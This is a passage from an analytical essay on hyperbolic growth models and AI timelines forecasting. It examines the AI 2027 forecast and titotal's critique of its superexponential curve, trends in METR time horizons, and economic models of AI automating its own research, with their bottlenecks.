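Fits to real population data have behaved similarly. A fit to data up to 1958 put the blow-up in late 2026, 69 years after the data ended. Johansen and Sornette used data up to 1998 and got 2078, 80 years ahead. Bellina and colleagues used data up to 2020 and got about 2084, 64 years ahead. Over 62 years, the predicted blow-up came only about five years closer. The three fits used different data and formulas, so this isn't a clean test, but the predicted date moved by more than 50 years, compared with the 1960 paper's margin of 5.5 years.

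AI Impacts extrapolated from separate periods of history rather than progressively longer ones. Output from about the year 0 to 500 gave a blow-up date between 1700 and 2000, output from 500 to 1000 gave about 2100, and output from 1300 to 1950 gave the late 20th century. Adding data from 2000 to 2019 also pushed back Roodman's date for output by 16 years. Von Foerster's claim about Charlemagne and Napoleon was an informal version of this test.

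To make the test fair, the forecaster should choose the formula, the starting year and the spacing of the data before seeing any of the dates. The fitting method should also allow for a result with no date. Ideally, each cut-off would use only the estimates available at the time, but this is impossible for ancient history because modern scholars compiled all the figures knowing what happened later.

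Researchers should fit the rival curves to data up to the same cut-off dates, and also compare how well the curves predict the next stretch of data. They can't check a blow-up date in advance, but they can check predicted growth over the 50 years after a cut-off. This test also accounts for the curves' different numbers of constants, because constants that merely fit noise tend to make predictions worse.

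Hanson ran one such test on his own models, using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the 20th century, and output actually grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted 22-fold growth. It gave a doubling time of 6.4 years for the industrial mode, close to the 6.3 years from the full data, but predicted that this mode would take over in about 2060, whereas the full data gave 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. He didn't report how a hyperbola would have done with the same cut-off.

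## How do AI forecasts use shrinking doubling times?

Forecasters extrapolate METR's record of time horizons to the task length at which AI could replace human programmers, and some assume that each doubling is easier than the last. That assumption often brings the forecast date forward by years. The best-known example is the AI 2027 timelines forecast, the source of the 4.5 months and 10% used earlier. It gives a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. But many curves fit that argument, and METR's tasks are too short to show which one AI is following.

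### From a time horizon to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best research engineer. The company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

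The simpler of their two methods, time-horizon extension, starts from the 15-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counts the doublings needed to reach the target. It sums the time those doublings take, adds about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about a month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. Finally, it shortens the estimate to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

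A simulation repeats this calculation thousands of times with different inputs. In each run, doubling times stay constant, shrink, or grow. Jurkovic gave a 50% probability to constant doubling times and 40% to shrinking ones, while Lifland gave 45% to each. Both gave 10% to growing doubling times, which might happen if every increase in task length required a lot of training on tasks of that length.

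Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for taking shrinking doubling times seriously. METR's data showed faster doublings from 2024 than over the longer record, though they noted that the faster figure came from few models. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. They weren't sure that this pattern would carry over to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Under the 10% rule, the doubling from one month to two takes about 63% as long as the doubling from one day to two.

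### Leaving the curve early

Lifland put more trust in the other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, which uses the time-horizon curve for only part of the forecast. The forecast starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Lifland guessed that the time horizon would then be about 2.5 hours. The method uses the curve to project growth from there to roughly 90 hours, the midpoint of his range on a logarithmic scale. After that, the forecasters directly estimate how many months AI will need to cope with large codebases, vague instructions and other difficulties of real work. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps total 24.5 months.

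Because the curve stops at about 90 hours, its singularity doesn't affect the calculation, and the shrink rate matters much less. Going from 2.5 to 90 hours takes about 5.2 doublings. Lifland's central doubling time for this stage is three months, so the doublings take 15.5 months if that time stays constant and 12.6 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the simpler method, which has a target of ten work-years, the same choice made a difference of three years, before accounting for any speed-up in research.

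But switching to the exponential curve didn't remove all of the assumed acceleration. As titotal pointed out, the forecasters had lowered the doubling time from 4.5 months to three partly because growth might be superexponential, and then used the lower figure even in the runs that were supposed to be exponential. The AI Futures Project later agreed that this was not ideal.

### Why this curve?

titotal's main complaint was that nobody had justified the choice of curve. Many different curves are superexponential, but the simulation used a single formula, with the shrink rate fixed at 10% in every superexponential run. The forecast didn't explain the 10% or allow for any uncertainty about it, although few inputs affect the date more. The rerun that started from 15 nanoseconds and still peaked in 2026 showed how much of the answer came from that assumption.

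titotal also thought the supporting arguments were weak. One of them, in a footnote, was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, so the true trend was more superexponential than it looked. But suppose that older models waited seven months for release and recent ones only one. The developers then finished those models over a longer period than the release dates suggest, so real progress was slower. The AI Futures Project accepted that this argument was mistaken.

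The recent fall in the doubling time was real evidence of faster growth, but it didn't favour a curve that keeps accelerating. Companies had recently begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions, which METR itself had warned might give a one-time boost. titotal expected long tasks to get harder, rather than easier, for systems that learn from huge numbers of examples, because there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur with a tutorial may manage a week's programming, but a year-long project usually needs someone with experience.

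To show how little the data constrain the choice, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's measurements. One has doublings that shrink by 8.38% each, starting from 4.6 months. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", has a squared term in its exponent:

H = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

H is the time horizon at 80% reliability, and t is the number of years since the simulation's start in spring 2025. (Base 2 is the one that reproduces titotal's dates.) The doubling time of H also keeps falling, but H stays finite at every date.

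| Years from the start | Shrinking doublings | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| -6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| -4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| -2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 4 work-months | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 work-years | 5 work-weeks |
| 5 | No value | 10 work-months |

The two curves are almost the same over the six years of METR's data. Two years after the data end, they differ by a factor of more than three, and after 4.6 years one of them is infinite. Both have three adjustable constants, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either. No statistical test on those data could have distinguished between them, because the gap between the curves is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

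titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving more weight to some models than to others. They reach Lifland's target of ten work-years in mid-2026, at the end of 2026, in 2029, in 2031, in 2035 and never. The earliest assumes a 20% shrink rate and dismisses the oldest models as too weak to measure properly. The last follows a logistic that flattens at 10 hours. titotal endorsed none of them.

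### Running the forecast backwards

A growth law used for forecasting should give reasonable values for the past. When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, its central superexponential curve didn't fit the earlier measurements at all. The exponential version fit somewhat better.

The AI Futures Project traced much of the mismatch to a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI research tools. When run backwards, the faulty code implied that these tools had slowed researchers down in the past. After the bug was fixed, the superexponential curve fitted the old data much better and the exponential curve fitted it worse. The forecasters admitted that the good fit was largely luck, because they hadn't checked the fit before publication.

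We can check the curves against past models, leaving out any research speed-up. METR's data give GPT-3, released in mid-2020, a horizon of about two seconds at 80% reliability. Going back from 15 minutes in March 2025, the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches two seconds in about mid-2019, a year too early. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve reaches it in late 2021, about a year and a half too late. So the past record doesn't rule out the 10% rule, but it gives little reason to prefer it to a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project gives little weight to models this old, which METR tested on a different kind of task, and thinks GPT-3's horizon should be about zero.

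The line on the chart that made the forecast famous didn't come from the model, as Lifland confirmed to titotal. According to the chart's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The AI Futures Project later found that the line didn't follow the 15% rule either. The plotting code had made the logarithm of the time horizon grow in line with e^(0.395t^1.15). That curve rises extremely fast but stays finite at every date, whereas the model's superexponential runs always had a blow-up date.

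### The forecasters' reply

The AI Futures Project rejected most of titotal's criticisms, though it agreed that many curves fit the data and that nobody should trust the model completely. But people already make choices that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to spend years at law school, and the forecasters thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone.

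They conceded that their reasoning about the curve had been underdeveloped and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. They still concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance, because of two arguments that don't depend on the recent data.

One argument, made in METR's original paper, is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as an AI that can do every task human experts can at a given success rate, would have an infinite time horizon at that rate, because there is no task length at which it would fall below the rate. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build AGI, the long-run trend must be "faster than exponential, with an asymptote at the date of AGI deployment".

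titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, because it seemed to require a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The AI Futures Project answered that no such task is needed. It defines a task's length by how long people take, not by its number of steps or some other measure of difficulty. An AI could find plenty of problems impossible and still have an infinite horizon, if it could do whatever humans can do.

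The reply distinguishes three possibilities for an AI that is better than humans at planning and at correcting its own mistakes:

- Its success rate rises with task length, so its horizon is infinite. This could happen because the forecasters allow an AI more time and computing power on longer tasks.
- Its success rate falls with task length but levels off above 80%. Its 80% horizon is again infinite.
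- Its success rate eventually falls below 80%, but only on extremely long tasks. Its horizon is then finite and enormous.

Lifland considers the first two much more likely than the third. He illustrates this with human programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal, and so could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time. This holds if the attempts are independent and the programmers can recognise a success, which is reasonable to assume for code with good tests but much less so for a vague, year-long project.

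Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies similar reasoning to present systems. It claims that progress is already well into the superexponential range for some software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI can keep noticing and fixing its mistakes. On many other tasks, poor judgement and trouble recognising mistakes still limit AI. If this is right, the shape of the overall curve depends on which tasks METR includes.

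The forecasters also argue that long tasks require many of the same skills. Whatever the subject, someone doing a project that takes months has to repeatedly divide work into parts, attempt each part, notice failures and revise the plan. Success on a one-minute task depends more on knowing a particular fact or technique. An improvement in planning should therefore help with many long tasks at once, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

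This partly addresses titotal's point about tutorials. If planning skills transfer from short projects to long ones, AI needs fewer examples of year-long projects. Otherwise, each new project length needs its own training data, and doublings could get harder. Neither side cited an experiment that measured how well the skills transfer.

### Does an infinite horizon require this curve?

The infinite-horizon argument supports some kind of superexponential growth if developers eventually build an AI that matches humans at every task length. It doesn't establish how fast doubling times shrink, whether that rate is constant, or when doublings start getting easier. Similarly, von Foerster's argument about human coalitions gave a reason for growth to speed up, but not for it to follow a power law.

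Under METR's method, a horizon could also become infinite along a different curve. METR fits a success rate that falls smoothly as tasks get longer. The log-odds of success, which are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, are zero at a 50% success rate. If the log-odds are a for one-minute tasks and fall by b with each doubling of task length, the 50% horizon is a/b doublings above one minute.

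If a rises steadily and b stays the same, AI gets better at tasks of every length, and the horizon grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. It can become infinite only if b falls to zero, which makes the success curve flat.

Suppose that a stays the same and b falls to zero at a steady rate over five years. If the horizon starts at six doublings above one minute, or about an hour, the next three doublings take 8.6, 6.4 and 5 months. The doubling time shrinks by about 25% per doubling at first, and by only 9% when the horizon reaches nearly nine work-years. The horizon becomes infinite after five years, so this curve satisfies METR's argument just as well as the AI 2027 curve does. But its shrink rate keeps falling, whereas Lifland's intuitions about coding tasks implied a shrink rate that rises with task length.

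The steady fall in b is only an illustration, but it suggests that forecasters could learn more from tracking whether the drop in success rates on longer tasks becomes less steep than from fitting another curve to the horizons alone.

Even if the horizon becomes infinite at some distant level of capability, its growth could be exponential almost up to that level. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in their original forecast, where they said it was unclear how much evidence an eventual infinity gave about the range they were forecasting. The reply allows for the same possibility, but says that an abrupt change near the end seems less likely than a gradual one.

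Lifland also wrote that he expects substantial acceleration to begin when horizons reach weeks or months, because planning starts to dominate at that length. A forecaster can therefore accept both of the group's arguments and still get a date much closer to the exponential one than to the one the 10% rule gives when applied from the start. Suppose every doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one work-month, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches ten work-years after about 65 months, compared with 37 months if the shrinking starts immediately and 73 if it never starts.

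Lifland's May 2025 update allowed for doubling times that begin to shrink later. It assigned a 25% chance that they shrink from the start, and the chance that shrinking had begun rose with the time horizon, eventually reaching about 90%. titotal saw no reason to expect such delayed curves. The argument about shared skills is one reason, and it supports a delayed curve better than one that accelerates from a time horizon of 15 minutes onwards.

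The infinity is also specific to this measure. The AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute and eventually level off.

### How far the corrections moved the date

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Fixing all of them and making a few smaller improvements moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

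The shape of the curve caused very little of this delay. The May 2025 update had already moved the median to February 2029, and the largest change, which added about 13 months, was to account better for diminishing returns in software research. Letting doubling times start shrinking later added about five months, and treating the shrink rate as uncertain added one. Fixing the bug that titotal found in the research speed-up added about nine months on its own.

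The project reasonably described revisions of this size as normal in a young field, but a model whose median moves by 27 months within a year of publication can't be used to distinguish between 2027 and 2029. The corrections also did not address titotal's main objection, because the superexponential runs still used the same formula.

### A setting for the difficulty of each doubling

The group's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaced both earlier methods. It ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the date. Effective compute is the computing power developers would need to train an equally capable system with the methods of a fixed reference year.

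The model has a parameter, d, for how difficult each doubling is compared with the last. If the first doubling needs effective compute to grow by τ orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the second needs dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. The total needed for an infinite horizon is τ/(1 - d), the same sum as T0/α with compute in place of time. With the median value of d = 0.92, the total is 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude as the first doubling needs.

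The blow-up date now depends on how fast effective compute grows, and it comes sooner if growth is faster. If growth stays steady and the first doubling takes 5.75 months, the horizon becomes infinite after about 72 months. If growth in orders of magnitude per year halves after 36 months, the remaining 36 months of growth take 72 months instead, and the blow-up comes after about 108 months. If effective compute levels off too early, the horizon stays finite.

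Setting d to 1 makes every doubling equally difficult, so the horizon grows exponentially as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate. Any acceleration then has to come from faster growth in effective compute. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, setting d to 1 delays the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the date becomes 2030.

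The faster doubling time therefore removes four of the five years that the change of curve added. Kokotajlo doubts that he should keep the other settings fixed, because the horizon needed to automate coding may depend on how one interprets the trend. Users can also set d above 1, which makes each doubling harder than the last.

The new model keeps d constant, which doesn't fit well with Lifland's intuition that the shrink rate rises with task length, but the group had found no better function that was comparably simple. Outsiders can now try other values of d more easily than before on the model's interactive website.

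With Lifland's settings, the new model's central path reaches a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. About four of those years come from changes in how the model treats research and its inputs. The other year comes from revised estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows. The 80% horizons rose more slowly during 2025 than the old model had predicted, which accounts for 0.6 of that year.

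### What METR's series shows now

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a doubling time of 89 days for data since 2024, compared with the figures given earlier of 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. All three are for 50% horizons. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, close to the figure in the original forecast.

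As with the earlier figures, a single switch to a faster exponential could explain the fall. Kokotajlo leaned towards that explanation in December 2025. He noted that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, which the infinite-horizon argument doesn't cover. He suspected that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training budget, so he expected growth to slow again. He still thought the speed-up might be the start of a climb to infinity.

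Doubling times estimated from only a few models are also sensitive to the starting date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The implied doubling time is about 7 months if measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, but about 4 months if measured from April, when AI 2027 was published and its simulation began with the same 15 minutes. The same result could therefore support either the old trend or the new one.

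More recent models have reached the 16-hour limit of what METR can reliably measure. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It said its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. METR has not published a time-horizon update since then.

The 16-hour limit comes too early to distinguish the AI 2027 curves. METR's January table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon as 60 minutes, which is four doublings below the limit. Those doublings take 18 months if each takes 4.5 months, and about 15.5 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The curves therefore reach the limit only about 2.5 months apart, although they later reach ten work-years three years apart.

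Actual progress seems to have been faster than either curve, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. METR evaluated the preview in March 2026, about 13 months after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This pace supports the forecasters' expectation of rapid growth, but not necessarily of shrinking doubling times, because a constant doubling time of 89 days would have produced the same increase in just under 12 months. The comparison is also rough, because the newer figure is a lower bound and METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

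Distinguishing superexponential from exponential growth in time horizons will require tasks that take people weeks or months. METR has to pay people to complete these tasks to measure how long they take, so if horizons keep doubling, the cost of measuring them will too. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR might have given up on these measurements by 2027, leaving forecasters unable to tell whether time horizons were heading for infinity or still growing exponentially.

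## Could AI restore the feedback that drove past acceleration?

AI could restore this feedback if AI systems can do research as well as people and if better AI makes up for new ideas getting harder to find. Money would then buy extra AI researchers, whereas in the past better technology supported a larger population. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating without ever more staff and computing power. The estimate is rough, and using a different published figure for one of its inputs would reverse the result.

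### Turning money into researchers

The demographic transition broke Kremer's loop because extra output no longer produced extra people to have ideas. If that is why growth stopped accelerating, the slowdown doesn't show that ideas had run out. Acceleration could resume if something else allowed extra output to produce more inventors.

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) suggested that AI might restore this feedback. In his account, industrial machinery partly made up for slower population growth, but the supply of new researchers still slowed, and AI could turn money into researchers directly. In his opening note, Alexander calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, who later defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel (note reproduced in Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019).

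In a 2021 report on explosive growth, Davidson concluded that world output could plausibly grow by 30% a year or more this century if AI learned to do nearly everything that workers do. The growth models that account for the past acceleration predict another one as soon as more output can again lead to more workers, which in this case would be AI systems.

A feedback loop through AI could run much faster than the old one through population. A child takes about 20 years to become a worker, but a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a computer to run it on. However, companies will add computers only if investors expect a profit, whereas population rose with output without anyone planning it.

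History supports the claim that this kind of feedback loop can speed up growth, but it provides little evidence of how strong a new one would be. The feedback exponent of about 1 that Kremer found for population reflects how farming, land and births responded to technology. None of these determines how fast AI improves, so forecasters need to estimate the strength of AI feedback separately.

### When the loop has a blow-up date

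The usual starting point is Charles Jones's equation for research, with one more exponent:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1-β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power can do. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. With λ = 0.8, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.74 times as much progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by 29% if the number of researchers stays the same.

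With a fixed number of human researchers, efficiency therefore grows more slowly than an exponential whenever β is above zero. The result can change if AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Ord substitutes this into the equation and holds computing power fixed, which gives

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ-β)

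where k is a constant. This is the general equation for hyperbolic growth, with a feedback exponent ε of λ - β. Each doubling of efficiency speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, through the extra researchers, and slows it by a factor of 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. The curve has a blow-up date only if λ is greater than β.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

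| λ | β | ε | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings (years) | Blow-up (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Never |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | -0.1 | 1.07 | 13.9 | Never |

Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 removes the blow-up date, but progress is still fast. Efficiency rises about a thousandfold in 14 years with no extra computing power. If computing power also grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows exponentially, doubling eight times for every doubling of computing power.

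With the same λ and β, the AI loop is weaker than the population loop. A 1% improvement in software supports only 1% more AI researchers, whereas a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people in Kremer's model. The population loop blows up if λ exceeds a third of β, so it would do so even with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.9. AI could therefore restore the link from output to researchers but not the old exponent, although ideas may get harder to find at different rates in farming and in software.

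The equation includes the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord calls the process it describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI developers can also work on making each system more intelligent.

### What past progress reveals about λ and β

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate from past growth rates than either exponent alone. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the gains from extra research effort exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

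Cunningham and colleagues put this ratio at about 1, the threshold. They use a 2024 study's estimate that efficiency tripled each year, and they take research effort, including staff and computing power for experiments, to have tripled too. They also cite estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. With research effort still tripling, those figures give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1. The value that Li and colleagues borrowed for illustration, 1.386, is within this range.

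Research effort is also hard to measure. Headcounts at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but they include people who aren't researchers. There are no public figures for how much of these companies' research spending goes to running AI systems. The calculation also assumes that efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, which would no longer be true if AI had already begun to speed up that growth.

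Even a precise ratio wouldn't determine the date of the blow-up. The first two rows of the table both have a ratio of 1.6, but the blow-up comes after 5.3 years in the first and 10.1 years in the second. To find the date, a forecaster needs the difference between λ and β as well as the current doubling time.

### How much of the research must AI do?

The equation above assumes that AI has already replaced every human researcher. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) also consider the period before that. They divide research into many tasks, some that machines can do and some that still need people. The outcome depends on how easily doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another.

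In the main case, AI can't easily restore the feedback, because the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, technology gets a one-time boost and returns to its old growth rate, provided ideas are getting harder to find. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is faster but still steady, because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. At 10% a year, for example, 35% of the tasks still need people after ten years, with 2.9 times as many people working on each.

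Once machines can do all the research, the equation becomes

dA/dt = K × A^φ

where K is the stock of machines and φ is 1 - β. Better technology raises output, part of the output pays for more machines, and the machines improve technology further. This is Kremer's loop with machines in place of people. Aghion and colleagues show that incomes become infinite in finite time if φ is above zero, which means β below 1.

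They call this a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. That could happen if machines did all ordinary work while technology improved at a fixed rate. They interpret Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045 as a Type I explosion.

A singularity doesn't require full automation if tasks can replace one another more easily. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in ordinary production and half in research, and φ is 0.5. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date if doubling technology multiplies output by more than about 1.4. But Aghion and colleagues think weak links are the natural assumption. If machines could replace people even more easily than in this example, accumulating machines would make growth explode without any AI.

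### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in economic statistics for signs that computers can easily replace other inputs. If they can, then as computers get cheaper they should account for a growing part of the economy. Productivity growth should speed up, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital rather than workers.

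Most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, wasn't speeding up. Capital's share of income was rising, as the theory predicts, but slowly enough to put a singularity at least a century away. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

His data came from a time when computers did very little research, so they can't rule out a change after AI learns to do it. But they are evidence against the idea that cheap computing alone is enough to accelerate growth. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while economic growth did not accelerate and may have slowed.

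### Slow tasks, scarce chips and physical limits

A few slow tasks can hold back a whole research process. Suppose AI speeds up the tasks that take 95% of researchers' time, while the remaining tasks take as long as before. If AI makes its share of the tasks 10 times as fast, research overall becomes about 7 times as fast. If AI makes them 100 times as fast, research becomes about 17 times as fast, and no further speedup of those tasks can make it more than 20 times as fast.

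The usual reply is that AI will take over the slow tasks too. If those tasks shrink from 5% of the original work to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from 20-fold to 100-fold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. The dispute is therefore largely about the pace of automation, and a record of steady growth under gradual automation can't settle it.

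Computing power is a more specific bottleneck. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and better software doesn't give them more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't end up in a released model.

If research effort depends equally on researchers and experiments, and the computing power for experiments is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only about 41%. The feedback exponent in the earlier equation then falls from λ - β to λ/2 - β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, it drops from 0.3 to -0.1, so the equation no longer gives a blow-up date.

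Smarter AI might get more out of each experiment, which would raise the exponent again. How far researchers can substitute for experiments is unknown. An attempt to measure this from changes in the prices of labour and computing was inconclusive.

Many past improvements in software also worked best on large training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or software quality, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising software quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. But they add that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because their computers kept getting bigger, and that with a fixed supply of compute, developers would look for methods that suit small runs.

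The other way to ease the bottleneck is to buy more chips. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Davidson and colleagues include both this economic loop and the loop within research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

The economic loop is slower and has its own obstacles. Investors, not customers, provide most of the money that AI companies spend, and computing can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

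Physical limits will eventually end any such process. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power plants, whose efficiency has risen only modestly and is capped by thermodynamics. Even if AI perfected every other part of the economy, inputs like these would still limit output. They add that ideas may run out too, since AI could help researchers find new ideas but wouldn't change what there is to find.

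How much this matters for a forecast depends on how far away the limits are. Software that already gets 50% of the possible performance from a chip can improve only twofold, but other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still be far from their limits. Ord adds that an explosion could stop well below the ultimate limits of intelligence, at the best that current chips, training data or types of algorithm allow. The minimum generation time could also turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth before AI reaches any of these limits.

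### The philosophical case against an intelligence explosion

Philosophers have debated a related claim, the singularity hypothesis, which says that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have defended it. Critics reply that intelligence would have to keep accelerating until it had grown by orders of magnitude, and that such an unusual growth pattern requires strong evidence. Bottlenecks, physical limits and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas make sustained acceleration less likely, and showing that AI can improve AI once doesn't establish that it can do so many times.

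The critics also point out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. In chess, the standard example, computers' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while hardware has improved exponentially.

Ord uses chess ratings to show that such comparisons depend on the choice of scale. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which is used to calculate the odds that one player beats another. Progress that is linear in Elo is therefore exponential in those odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. A logarithm goes to infinity only when the original quantity does, so switching between these two scales can't create or remove a singularity.

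This weakens the argument from chess, but a forecast of a blow-up still needs evidence. λ doesn't have to exceed β at every level for a blow-up to occur, because faster growth at some levels can make up for slower growth at others. But the outcome does depend on growth at all the levels still ahead. Current data cover only a narrow range of levels and don't clearly show λ above β even there.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

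Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Because AI hasn't replaced human researchers, the answer depends on how much a better model adds to research, as well as on λ and β.

Capability here is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a model gains one point from roughly 15% more effective compute. If λ/β is 1, efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, so the loop sustains an acceleration only if each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

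The observed gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high, and it covers only engineers' work, which is one of the inputs to research.

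The threshold is also uncertain. This table shows its value for four of the published estimates of efficiency growth, if research effort still triples every year.

| Growth in efficiency each year | λ/β | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With 10-fold growth, the threshold falls below 9%, and the same survey would imply that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. A lower estimate of AI's benefits would reverse that result. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points comes to only about 4% a point. The acceleration has probably not begun yet, but the calculation can't exclude the possibility that it has. In a July 2026 research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's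 authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If each point added 4% to research effort over the first eight points and 13% over the next eight, the average would be about the same, but the latest models would be close to the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That reflects heavy use, but progress may not have sped up in proportion.

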